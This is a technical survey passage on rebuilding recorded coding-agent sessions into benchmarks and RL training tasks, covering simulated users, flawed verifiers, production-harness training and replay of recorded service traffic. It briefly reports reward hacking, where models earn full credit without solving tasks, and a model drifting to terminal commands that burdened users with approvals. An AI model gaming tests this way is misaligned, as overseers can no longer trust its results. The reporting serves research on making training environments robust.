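To turn a recorded session into a task that an agent can attempt repeatedly, a developer has to restore the codebase, create a way to score the result and simulate the user. Wu and colleagues at Meta did this for 109 sessions in SWE-Together (June 2026), a benchmark for comparing finished models. A training set would need the same steps.

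### From a session to a task

In the invoice session from the previous section, the user asked for a CSV file, corrected the date format, switched to Excel and then reported a missing library.

Wu and colleagues first filter the sessions with fixed rules, which require several genuine user messages, real edits by the agent and a public, reasonably mature repository. The rules also exclude sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change. The researchers then use a language model to check, from a summary of each remaining session, whether an agent could redo the main work on an isolated machine. This check removes sessions whose main result was a deployment, a set of sorted bug reports, or anything else that needs private credentials or a live service. The invoice session would pass if its repository were public, because its result is a change to the code.

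An agent then downloads the repository at a fixed commit inside a sandbox isolated from the developer's machine. Otherwise, the task might work only because of a saved password or a fix that is already in place.

A project often needs more than its declared libraries to run, since developers also rely on programs installed on their own computers. SessionFarmer, a system that Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, looks for these programs in the recorded commands and ignores any whose name doesn't appear word for word in the log. An agent installs everything into a container image, a frozen copy of the software environment. The image must work offline with both the code from before the session and the code from after it. Installing everything in advance can make the task easier than the original. If the image already includes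 the library that was missing at 10:25, the new agent won't encounter that error.

Next, the developer decides how much of the goal to reveal at the start. *REAP* (2026) gives the agent the user's original prompt word for word and has no simulated user. SWE-Together also starts from the user's first message, but a simulated user supplies the rest. SessionFarmer writes a new description that lists every requirement still in force at the end of the session. If the user had asked for a CSV file and later switched to Excel, the description would list only the Excel file.

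The opening message often leaves out part of what the user wants. In 88% of SessionFarmer's tasks, some requirement came from a later message. When Lu and colleagues had a model write descriptions from only the opening message, the descriptions covered 26% of the requirements for work that spanned several sessions and 49% for single sessions. With the full record, they covered 75% and 78%. But the median description is about 350 words long, so it is again the kind of complete specification that real users seldom write.

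The last step before the simulator is the verifier. SWE-Together combines newly written tests with a judging model, which first writes a list of goals for the task. It then marks each goal g as met or not in every attempt, and the score is

score = Σ_g w_g · 1[g met]

where the weights w_g add up to 1 and the bracket equals 1 if the goal is met and 0 otherwise. An attempt passes at 0.85. The code from the original session passes in only 73 of the 93 tasks that have a usable copy of it. About a third of the goals it misses concern the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which code alone cannot satisfy. A model's pass rate is therefore better compared with 78% than with 100%.

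### How many sessions survive

SWE-Together kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, or 0.97%. Wu and colleagues give no breakdown by filter, but Lu and colleagues give one for SessionFarmer. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which builds tasks from recordings of command-line work, also includes a breakdown of its own filtering.

| Stage | TerminalWorld | SessionFarmer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 80,870 recordings | 5,851 sessions, grouped into 2,708 clusters of related work |
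| Left after filtering | 9,492 (12%) | 338 pieces of work (12% of the number of clusters) |
| Left after rebuilding the environment | 5,035 (53% of the previous stage) | Counted with the next stage |
| Final tasks | 1,530 (30% of the previous stage) | 242 (72% of the previous stage) |

Some of these losses come from limited budgets. More than 90% of the environments that TerminalWorld failed to rebuild hit a spending limit or a software error. At the final stage, 37% of the rejected tasks hit a cost limit, and 61% were unsolvable or impossible to check.

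The choice of filters also greatly affects how many tasks a set of sessions yields. SessionFarmer and SWE-Together both drew on the same 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, but SessionFarmer got 242 tasks from them and SWE-Together got 48. SessionFarmer probably keeps more because it doesn't require sessions to contain enough conversation to build a simulated user.

Companies may get better results from their own records. SessionFarmer produced 56 tasks from 375 sessions on one private codebase. Engineers who had written the original code accepted the restated goal in all 52 reviews that reached that step. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) kept 852 of 5,291 candidate tasks from office work at an AI startup.

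### A simulated user that reacts

Resending the user's old messages fails as soon as the new agent does something different. If it puts the year first from the start, the recorded message from 10:06 would be a complaint about a mistake the agent didn't make. If it asks which file format the accountants need, the recording contains no answer.

SWE-Together's simulator is a language model that decides what to do after each of the agent's turns. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask the agent to check something external, or stay silent, which is the default. Its instructions list what the original user wanted and when each follow-up message makes sense. It also receives its own earlier decisions and a summary of the agent's latest turn. In the invoice example, the simulator would mention the date format only if the agent got it wrong.

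Wu and colleagues measure how much steering an agent needed:

User Correction = N_correction + 0.2 · N_nudge

A correction says that something is wrong, while a nudge only hints at it. Two corrections and one nudge give 2.2. A second measure checks the simulator itself:

Intent Coverage = 0.7 · recall + 0.3 · precision

Recall is how fully the simulator expressed the original user's requests, and precision is how well its messages stayed within their scope.

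Seven models each attempted every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 63% of its runs with a User Correction of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 did worst, with 40% and 2.17. Pass rate and User Correction had a correlation of −0.92, so models that passed more often tended to need less correction.

Intent Coverage was between 0.68 and 0.72 for all seven models, which suggests that they faced similar users. But recall was 0.71 to 0.74, so the simulator left out more than a quarter of what the real users had asked for. Four people compared real and simulated conversations and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the messages are believable, but not that the original user would have sent them.

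### Modelling why the user spoke

SWE-Together's simulator can choose when to send a message, but the content and order of its messages follow the recording. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found that this often leaves it with nothing useful to say. In 96% of replays, the simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in.

SWE-WhatIf models the reasons behind a user's messages. For each session, it lists the user's intents, the criteria for satisfying them, and the conditions that led the user to raise or drop them. In one session, a user wanted a command-line tool to print its help text in certain cases. A code review then suggested adding a hint to explain why the text appeared, and the user asked for it. SWE-WhatIf stores this request as an intent that stays blocked until a review suggests the hint.

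After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, ordinary code updates the status of each intent, and a language model writes the next message in the user's style. In one replay, the simulated user never asked for a hint because the new agent's review didn't suggest one, but in another, the review suggested a hint and the user asked for it.

Kim and colleagues compared two simulators on 89 real sessions. A judging model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both simulators got middling scores, 53.2 for SWE-WhatIf and 51.3 for SWE-Together. Over three replies in a row, they scored 44.9 and 40.4, respectively. When Kim and colleagues paraphrased the sessions, the two did about equally well.

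The recordings can't show how a user would have answered a different agent, so Kim and colleagues tested a simpler prediction. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the user had objected to and another to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should make the second agent look better. They scored each replay as

s · (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of goals met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% is chance. With SWE-Together it won 55.6%, which could be luck. It won 50.6% with a simulator adapted from *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time.

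SWE-WhatIf's simulated user makes different mistakes from SWE-Together's. In 52% of replays it asked for extra work that the real user never requested, such as another round of checks, and in 33% it asked for something too early. An agent trained with it might learn to do the extra work without being asked.

Kim and colleagues also had 16 people bring their own sessions. Each participant predicted how three agents would rank, then read replays of up to three turns without knowing which agent was which. Afterwards, 14 changed their rankings and 10 changed their first choice. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. The participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. The study didn't check whether the participants' new rankings predicted how well the agents would later work for them.

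There is some evidence that the rankings are realistic. SWE-WhatIf's ranking of five models had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from Agent Arena, which uses real users' sessions, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's. But with only five models, that difference amounts to the order of a single pair.

### Training on simulated conversations

None of these projects trained a model on the rebuilt sessions. The clearest evidence of a training gain comes from Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They instead use SWE-chat to learn how users behave, then add simulated users to existing programming tasks that have tests.

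AutoInteract first gives a language model, the simulator, part of a real conversation and a profile of the user, and has it write the user's next message. A judging model compares this message with the real one and explains the differences. An optimiser then uses the explanation to rewrite the simulator's instructions. The profiles record habits such as how vague a user is and how often they push back. A model then writes variants of the profiles that keep those habits but change the surface details.

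Next, the simulated user discusses a task with a copy of the model to be trained. The simulated user can see the solution and the tests, which keeps its requests consistent with the task, but it must not reveal them. AutoInteract keeps a conversation only if the model to be trained scores at most 40% on the task and a stronger model scores at least 70%. If a conversation fails these or other checks, AutoInteract revises the simulated user's instructions and tries again, up to five times. For tasks in real codebases, the revisions raised the share of accepted conversations from 27% to 51%. At first, the most common fault was that the simulated user gave away details of the solution.

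During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at responding to the last user message, and the original tests score them. Li and colleagues compared the resulting model with the untrained model and with one trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks without the conversations. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Further training | Multi-turn programming problems solved | SWE-Together runs passed | User Correction |
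|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
| 4 billion | Original tasks | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| 4 billion | AutoInteract | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| 27 billion | None | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| 27 billion | Original tasks | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
| 27 billion | AutoInteract | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

AutoInteract gave the best success rates at both model sizes. On SWE-Together, the larger model succeeded in only about 8 more of 218 runs than it did without further training, so the gain could be due to chance. The gain on multi-turn programming problems is much larger, but Li and colleagues built that test with the same conversation patterns they used for training.

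The models trained with AutoInteract solved more tasks than the untrained ones, but they also needed more correction. One possible reason is that, during training, the model writes only the final response and the simulated user never replies to it. The model therefore gets no reward for asking a good question early in the conversation.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time with the smaller model. Its average score over three benchmarks was 34.0 with the full method. The score fell to 32.0 without the user behaviour learned from SWE-chat, to 28.2 without multi-turn conversations, and to 25.0 when a judging model replaced the tests in selecting the data. The real user data helped, but much less than using tests to select the data. Even that small gain may be overstated, because 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks also come from SWE-chat.

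### The work that drops out

Rebuilt sessions are a biased sample of real use. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), researchers commonly rewrite tasks to fit a verifier and drop those that are hard to check automatically. SWE-Together's filters exclude deployments and other work on live systems, although operations had grown to about a fifth of Claude Code sessions by April 2026. They also exclude sessions where the agent only explains code, which is the most common specific request in SWE-chat. A developer training on rebuilt sessions would need another way to cover this work.

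Simulated users leave out some behaviour too. The simulated user in SWE-Together cannot interrupt the agent during a turn or edit files, both of which real users do. SWE-WhatIf assumes that the user accepted everything they didn't object to. The user in the invoice session never noticed that refunded invoices were missing, so the simulated user wouldn't notice either, and a verifier written from the session probably wouldn't test for them.

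### Tests that reject correct work

Most rebuilt sessions need new tests, since the original change touched no test file in 58% of SessionFarmer's tasks. SessionFarmer requires its tests to pass the original solution and reject deliberately broken versions of it. Even so, the tests often check for incidental details of the original code, such as a function's name. In 30 tasks whose tests needed revision, the first versions of the tests rejected 68% of one model's correct solutions and 81% of another's.

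SessionFarmer reduces this by having a fresh agent attempt the task and revising any test that misjudges the attempt. On the same 30 tasks, wrongful rejections fell to 34% and 49%, but the share of wrong solutions that the tests accepted rose from 8% and 12.5% to 24% and 30%.

An audit of SWE-Gym, a public training set built from GitHub issues, shows the effect of such errors on training most clearly. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two language models look for checks that required something the issue never mentioned. For each suspicious check, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had tests that rejected a correct fix. Some of these verdicts are probably wrong, since two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspicious checks and both agreed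 with only 33 of them.

In one task, the issue didn't specify the wording of a requested warning, but the test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. The update therefore taught the model to match a sentence it couldn't have known was required.

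Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The original and audited sets were equally difficult. The figures are the average percentages of tasks solved on two benchmarks that share no codebase with the training tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2 | 53.8 |
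| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with those the model never solved replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests to catch wrong fixes | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing the tasks added 2.4 and 2.7 points. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. Of those tasks, 74% had faulty tests, but they hardly affected training because nearly every attempt scored zero. The harm more likely comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which the shortcut keeps. These supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned anything. The audit also left more hard tasks that the model could solve, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

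The extra tests made no detectable difference. At least 26% of the fixes that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong, but the extra tests caught only a quarter of these. The benchmarks can't show whether the model learned to write fewer wrong fixes, because their tests also accept some.

Lenient tests matter more once a model learns to exploit them. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) patches environments during training whenever the model finds a way to earn full credit without solving the task. Across 20 experiments, this cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of new tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. In SWE-Gym, by contrast, the share of passing fixes that the extra tests would have rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training, which suggests that the model was making ordinary mistakes and had not learned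 to exploit lenient tests.

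## Training inside the production harness

Even when a rebuilt session restores the right code and the right request, the agent may attempt the request in a harness that no customer uses. Many training frameworks have a simple harness, with a short system prompt, a few tools and a loop that returns each tool's output to the model. A shipped coding agent also adds instructions about the product, checks tool calls before running them, retries failed requests and hands parts of a job to sub-agents. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

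All of this changes what the model reads before each decision. After compaction, for instance, the model has to continue from a summary of work it can no longer see in full, and a model trained in a simple loop may never have done that. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, write each decision as

aᵢ ~ π_θ(· | pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the prompt that the harness assembles for the i-th call to the model, and aᵢ is the model's response. In a simple loop, pᵢ is the whole history so far. In a production harness it is whatever the harness sends, and the training program sees only the prompts and responses.

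### A second copy of Cursor

A company that owns its product can run a separate copy of it for training. Cursor trained Composer 2, released in March 2026, with tools and prompts that match those in its code editor. Some of these tools depend on servers outside the agent's machine. For example, semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, needs an index of the codebase. Cursor therefore maintains a shadow deployment of its backend, a copy of the production servers that handles tool calls from training.

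Each rollout gets its own virtual machine, which can run a full development environment with a browser. The machines come from Anyrun, the platform that also runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers. Each Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 machines per second. Anyrun can also copy a machine in the middle of a task, including its memory. If a training job crashes, Cursor can restore the codebase from a copy and pass it to the verifier instead of repeating a long rollout.

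Internet traffic from these machines goes through a proxy called Anygress, which enforces rules about which requests are allowed and removes sensitive headers. Programs need no special settings to use it, so they connect much as they would on a developer's computer.

Cursor also deliberately makes training differ from the product in some ways. It checks tool-call arguments more strictly, so that the model learns to write them precisely, and it removes some tools from some environments.

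Training also covers compaction. When a rollout outgrows the model's context, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so summaries that lose important information become less likely. Cursor found that summaries trained this way led to fewer errors than separately prompted ones and used far fewer tokens.

AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, gives one reason to train with the real tools. Semantic search improved the first Composer's score on questions about codebases by 23.5%, an unusually large gain compared with other models. Robinson attributes the size of the gain to training Composer with the tool. That is plausible, but the experiment only switched the tool on and off at test time and didn't include a Composer trained without it.

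### One harness or several

Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, also trained its model SWE-1.5 in Cascade, the editor's own harness. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which staff used the model, noticed problems with Cascade, changed its tools and prompts, and retrained the model in the new version. SWE-1.5 did worse in other harnesses, partly because more of its tool calls failed, but Teo and colleagues give no figures.

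The next model was still trained for Windsurf, but it picked up a habit that annoyed users. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that SWE-1.6 had learned to search with terminal commands instead of the search tools, because this solved tasks faster. Windsurf users had to approve each command, sometimes every 10 to 20 seconds, and training probably didn't penalize the model for those interruptions. Cursor also saw Composer 2 drift towards using only the terminal, and it adds rewards to correct such habits when they appear.

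The Chinese video company Kuaishou used several harnesses, most of them made by other companies, to train KAT-Coder, which was released in the same month as SWE-1.5. According to *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the team ran early versions of the model in Claude Code, Cline, Roo Code and CodeFlicker, recorded the sessions and trained the model to imitate them.

These recordings were messier than those from research harnesses. Many tool calls failed, so Zhan and colleagues excluded the failed calls from the training loss but kept the model's attempts to recover. Compaction and switches between planning and coding broke sessions into pieces that didn't follow on from each other, so the researchers trained on each piece separately. The finished model solved 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code. Zhan and colleagues didn't train a version without the production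 recordings, so the recordings' contribution is unknown.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes Kuaishou's later move from imitation to reinforcement learning in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands and a minimal harness. It lists three ways a model can become too dependent on one harness: producing only one format of tool call, relying on the history arriving in a particular order, and relying on the harness to signal when to reflect and when to stop.

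Kuaishou also adds realistic faults to some recorded tasks, such as missing libraries and cut-off output, so that the model practises recovering from them. Accidental faults, however, can corrupt the reward. The test machine itself failed in about 16% of early rollouts, and a related bug gave 6–7% of samples the wrong result. Fixing such problems brought the overall error rate below 2% and cut the frequency of training collapses by about 90%.

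### Training on tokens the model never chose

A developer who doesn't own a harness can still train in it by redirecting its model calls. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between an unmodified harness and the model. The proxy translates each request, records the model's response and returns it in the format the harness expects. This works even for closed-source harnesses, because they all have to call a model.

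But harnesses exchange text with the model, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from He and colleagues, the model generates "having" as two tokens, "h" and "aving". The harness stores the word as text and puts it in the next prompt, where the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits it into "hav" and "ing". If the trainer rebuilds the session from the text, it will adjust the probability of "hav" followed by "ing" instead of the tokens the model generated.

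Token fidelity means training on exactly the tokens the model sampled. The tokens can change when words are split differently, when the chat template, which adds the markers between messages, drops a marker from an earlier turn, or when some software changes the spacing of a tool call or repairs its syntax. Kuaishou found mismatched tokens in about 40% of samples from tasks with around 200 turns.

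The usual remedy is to save the tokens as the model samples them rather than reconstruct them from text. In *ClawGym II* (2026), the harness works with the text and the trainer reads the original tokens. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), the model server converts messages into tokens and overrides any tokens that the agent supplies. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) notes that most such work prevents the mismatch without measuring how much it would have changed the update.

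The saved tokens still have to be assembled into training samples. Training on every model call separately is slow because the trainer reprocesses the same long history for each call. Xu and colleagues cut the time for three training steps from 190 minutes to 35 by joining calls from the same conversation. Some frameworks join calls by pasting the original tokens into the next prompt. But if the model generated "h" and "aving" and then read the word as "hav" and "ing" in the next prompt, restoring the original tokens makes its next response slightly off-policy. The method from He and colleagues joins two calls only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new training sample.

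Compaction and sub-agents also split rollouts into multiple samples, an average of 2.4 per rollout in He and colleagues' coding experiments. This affects how rollouts are compared. Suppose a successful rollout (reward 1) is split into three samples and a failed one (reward 0) stays whole. The average reward is 1/2 if the trainer counts rollouts and 3/4 if it counts samples. Averaging over samples halves the credit each successful sample gets, only because the harness split the work. He and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over rollouts.

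The trainer and the software that runs the model can compute different probabilities even for identical tokens. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Small numerical differences can send the same token to different sub-networks in the two programs, so Cursor records the selections made during the rollout and reuses them in training, except for implausible ones.

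Control fidelity concerns which model calls count as the policy's actions. A production agent also calls the model in the background to summarise the conversation, update its memory or prepare a connection. In a plain log, these calls look like steps in the task, so a trainer that doesn't separate them will reward or penalise them too. Cursor deliberately trains Composer 2 to write summaries, so those calls do count as actions.

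### The method of *Train What You Deploy*

*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team preserved both kinds of fidelity while training models in KCoder, a production coding agent for the terminal. They used the shipped program with special settings.

For each rollout, a fresh copy of KCoder starts on an isolated virtual machine and connects to an adapter that imitates an ordinary model provider. KCoder sends the session's identifier as its access key, so the adapter can keep hundreds of simultaneous sessions apart. The adapter converts each request into tokens and passes them to the model in training. It gets back the sampled tokens with their log-probabilities, converts the response into KCoder's format and delivers it. The adapter saves the turn only after delivery, so a response lost to a broken connection doesn't enter the training data.

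KCoder runs in a training mode that switches off every background call, including automatic summaries, memory updates and retries. If the conversation gets too long, the turn ends with an error. An automatic test runs one tool call and checks that KCoder sends exactly two requests to the model, one before the tool runs and one after. KCoder also labels each request as coming from the main agent or a sub-agent, and the adapter can reject unlabeled requests.

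At the end of the session, the adapter arranges the saved turns in a tree, because a retry or a sub-agent can start a new branch. It compares the tokens in each later prompt with the saved ones and sorts the result into one of three classes:

- **Clean:** all the tokens match, so the model's response can be used for training.
- **Realign:** the mismatch starts inside the latest response, perhaps because KCoder rewrote a tool call. The response stays as context, but the model doesn't train on it.
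- **Fork:** the mismatch starts earlier, so the adapter opens a new branch. Both branches can be used, but a response that they share counts only once.

A loss mask then controls which tokens affect the weights. In simplified form, the direction of the update is

g = Σₜ mₜ · A · ∇_θ log π_θ(zₜ | z₍<ₜ₎)

where zₜ is the t-th token, A is how much better the rollout did than its group's average, and the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens to learn from and 0 for all others. For the start of the invoice session, the mask might look like this:

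| Text | Where it came from | mₜ |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and the request for a CSV file | Harness and user | 0 |
| A command to search for the billing page's code | Policy | 1 |
| The search results | Tool | 0 |
| An edit that the harness later reformatted | Policy, but the tokens no longer match | 0 |
| The final message to the user | Policy | 1 |

The reward comes from a test that the system copies onto the machine only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read it.

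The main weakness is the training mode, in which the model never practises continuing from a summary or using KCoder's memory, although customers may have both switched on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't match every deployed configuration. Cursor's approach seems better for long tasks, because Composer 2 practises with compaction and learns to write good summaries.

### How much the masks matter

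Li and colleagues report that the log-probabilities computed by the trainer and the serving software differed by at most 0.024, or about 2.4% in the probability itself. They don't report how often each class of mismatch occurred.

Li and colleagues also compared the masked update with one that used the full response. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.076, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so masking changed the update's direction almost completely. The unmasked update was also 2.78 times as large. These figures don't separate retokenisation from other reasons for masking, and Li and colleagues didn't train a model without the mask to see whether it would do worse.

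Their final test scores can't settle that question either, because they compare two learning algorithms in the same harness: DPPO, which limits how far the policy can move in an update, and C-DPPO, a stricter version that Li and colleagues propose. On 100 terminal tasks, the 5-billion-parameter model solved 37 when trained with C-DPPO and 34 with DPPO, and the 10-billion-parameter model solved 44 and 41. Each score has a standard error of about 5 tasks, so a difference of 3 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they trained each model only once with each algorithm.

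### Production harnesses against simpler ones

Xu and colleagues trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model in four coding harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it had trained in. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified that it solved:

| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
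| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Training helped most in Codex, the harness that gave the model the most trouble. Even after training, the model scored lower in Codex than it had in any of the other three harnesses before training, so much of the gain in Codex probably came from learning its unfamiliar format. The experiment didn't train a copy of the model in a simple harness and then test it in these four, so some of the gains may not have required training in the production harness.

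Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some models in a simple harness, some in 18 variants of that harness, and some in OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant. The models trained on office-style and coding tasks and were then tested in Claude Code. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks.

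| Reinforcement learning in | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 32.0 |
| One simple harness | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| OpenClaw | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| 18 variants of the simple harness | 37.2 | 41.2 |

Training in OpenClaw was better than training in one simple harness, but by less than a point for the larger model. Using a variety of harnesses helped more than using a complex one. Nobody trained a model in Claude Code, so these results can't show how much a developer gains by training in the harness its customers use. Measuring that gain would require training one model in the product's harness and another in a simple one, on the same tasks, and testing both in the product.

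### The cost of depending on one harness

Bai and colleagues also measured how much a model loses when it leaves its training harness. On one of the three benchmarks, the larger model scored as follows:

| Training | Original simple harness | 18 unfamiliar variants | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 variants | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points in unfamiliar variants, while the one trained in 18 harnesses lost only 1. This is good evidence that the first model depended on details of its harness. But both models scored at least 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the simple harness, so most of that loss has another cause, such as Claude Code suiting these models or tasks less well.

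Reinforcement learning in one harness still improved scores in others. Before training, the same model scored 34.8 in the unfamiliar variants and 37.6 in Claude Code. *Harness-S* (2026) similarly found that gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although scores there were lower than in the training harness. These losses are much smaller than the collapse that Thangarajah and colleagues saw in OpenCode.

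The evidence is weaker for large commercial models. Cursor ran four other companies' models on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own harness, and all four scored 2 to 8 points lower than their makers had reported. The harness may not be the reason, because Cognition tried to reproduce OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3-Codex in three harnesses, including OpenAI's own, and still scored slightly below it. That fits Liu and Han's finding that larger models are less sensitive to a change of harness.

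The choice of variants matters as well as their number. Bai and colleagues divided the harness into the system prompt, tools, tool output, context management and workflow, and made three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Some changes were drastic, such as replacing the tools' names with meaningless labels and adding fake tools. They chose 18 combinations in which every pair of versions from different parts appears exactly twice. With the same training budget, a random set of 18 and the full set of 243 both did worse.

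A developer can also train with several harnesses in one stage and the shipped harness in another. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised training that included recordings from OpenHands, OpenCode and a minimal harness, followed by reinforcement learning in the harness that customers use. Some variety could be worthwhile even for a company with a single product, because production harnesses change often and variety lowered the score of Bai and colleagues' model in the original harness by only 0.2 points. Whether such variety protects a model against successive updates to the same harness is still untested.

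## Replaying recorded service traffic

When training can't use the real services, record-and-replay can answer a production harness's tool calls by returning stored real responses to matching requests. Software testers widely use it to replace services that are slow, costly or unavailable, and several research teams have used it to train agents.

### From capture to response

A proxy or a modified client library intercepts each request to the service and saves it with the response. Ordinary monitoring logs often lack the data needed for replay. Zhang (2026) notes in *MIRAGE* that production traces usually contain the address and status code of each call but not the content of the response. Retries and redirects can also turn one call by the agent into several network requests. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes in *NovaFabric* an open-source recorder that groups these requests into a single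 logical call, so that a replay doesn't count them twice.

The recorder should remove secrets before saving anything. Secret scanners usually look for known patterns, such as the format of a particular company's access keys. NovaFabric's scanner misses passwords, some login tokens, database connection strings and personal data in general, so a scanned recording of real traffic may still contain confidential data.

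The recorder also has to handle fields that differ between otherwise identical requests. *MintAct* (2026) describes a system that records all the traffic of a browsing session, strips timestamps and session identifiers by fixed rules, and replays the pages with no network connection. The rest of the request becomes the key for finding the response. In *StableToolBench* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, the key consists of the tool's category, the tool, the function name and the arguments. The replay program computes each new request's key in the same way and returns the response stored under that key. If no stored key matches, the request is a miss.

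### One recorded exchange

In this invented exchange, an agent creates an invoice on 31 August.

| Part of the exchange | Recorded value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Create an invoice | Must match |
| Access key | A secret code | Delete before saving |
| Request identifier | A random string | Ignore when matching |
| Time sent | 31 August, 10:14:07 | Ignore when matching |
| Customer and amount | C-118, €240 | Must match |
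| Due date | 30 September | Depends on the task |
| Response: invoice number | 5021 | Return unchanged, because later requests will use it |
| Response: time created | 31 August, 10:14:08 | Return unchanged, or shift to the rollout's date |

If the program compared the random string or the time sent, no later request would match. The due date is harder to handle. If the task says "due in 30 days" and training runs on a later day than the recording, a correct agent will send a different date from the recorded one, and its request won't match. But a program that ignores all dates will also accept a wrong due date. One fix is to set the rollout's clock to the day of the recording.

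Another problem is that earlier writes can change the correct response to a request. Before this exchange, a request for customer C-118's invoices returned an empty list, and afterwards the same request returned invoice 5021. A store that matches on the request alone can't determine which response to return. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in coding, where an agent reads a file, changes it and reads it again, but a simple cache returns the old contents.

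TVCACHE's solution is to arrange earlier tool calls in a tree and return a stored result only if the agent has made exactly the same calls up to that point. Otherwise it finds the longest shared history, restores a saved copy of the agent's isolated machine if there is one, and runs the remaining calls for real. This gives the right answer as long as the same calls always have the same effect, but it produces fewer matches. On average, 14–25% of calls matched in terminal tasks, 33% in database queries and 64% in questions about videos. Developers can mark calls that only read data, which TVCACHE then leaves out of the history. Without such marks, an agent that looked up an exchange rate before creating the invoice would no longer match the recording.

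### The chance of covering a whole rollout

A log holds answers only to requests that somebody made. If each call has an independent chance q of being in the log, the chance that a rollout of n calls never misses is

P(no miss) = qⁿ

If a rollout makes 50 calls and each independently has a 98% chance of matching a recording, about 36% of rollouts finish without a miss. At 95% per call, about 8% do. For 90% of rollouts to finish without a miss, each call would need about a 99.8% chance of a match.

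Real calls aren't independent. An agent that has made one unusual request is more likely to make another, so misses tend to cluster in the same rollouts, and more rollouts are fully covered than the formula predicts. But q can fall during training as the policy moves away from the behaviour of the agent that made the recording. Adding recordings mostly improves coverage of common requests. Errors and borderline cases are rare in the traffic, so they are covered last.

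Recorded responses can cover an agent's requests much more easily when few requests are possible. In *MM-VeriAgent*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use nine tools, such as web search and detectors of manipulated images, to check posts that combine text and an image. Each tool always receives the same input for a given post, so there are nine possible requests per post. Five recorded attempts by another model were enough to answer every call during training. In *Firefly*, where agents choose their own arguments, Lu and colleagues found that 78.9% of the responses reaching the agent were exact copies of recorded ones. If every call had that chance of returning an exact copy, only about 9% of ten-call rollouts would consist entirely of exact copies.

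### Replay in recommendation systems

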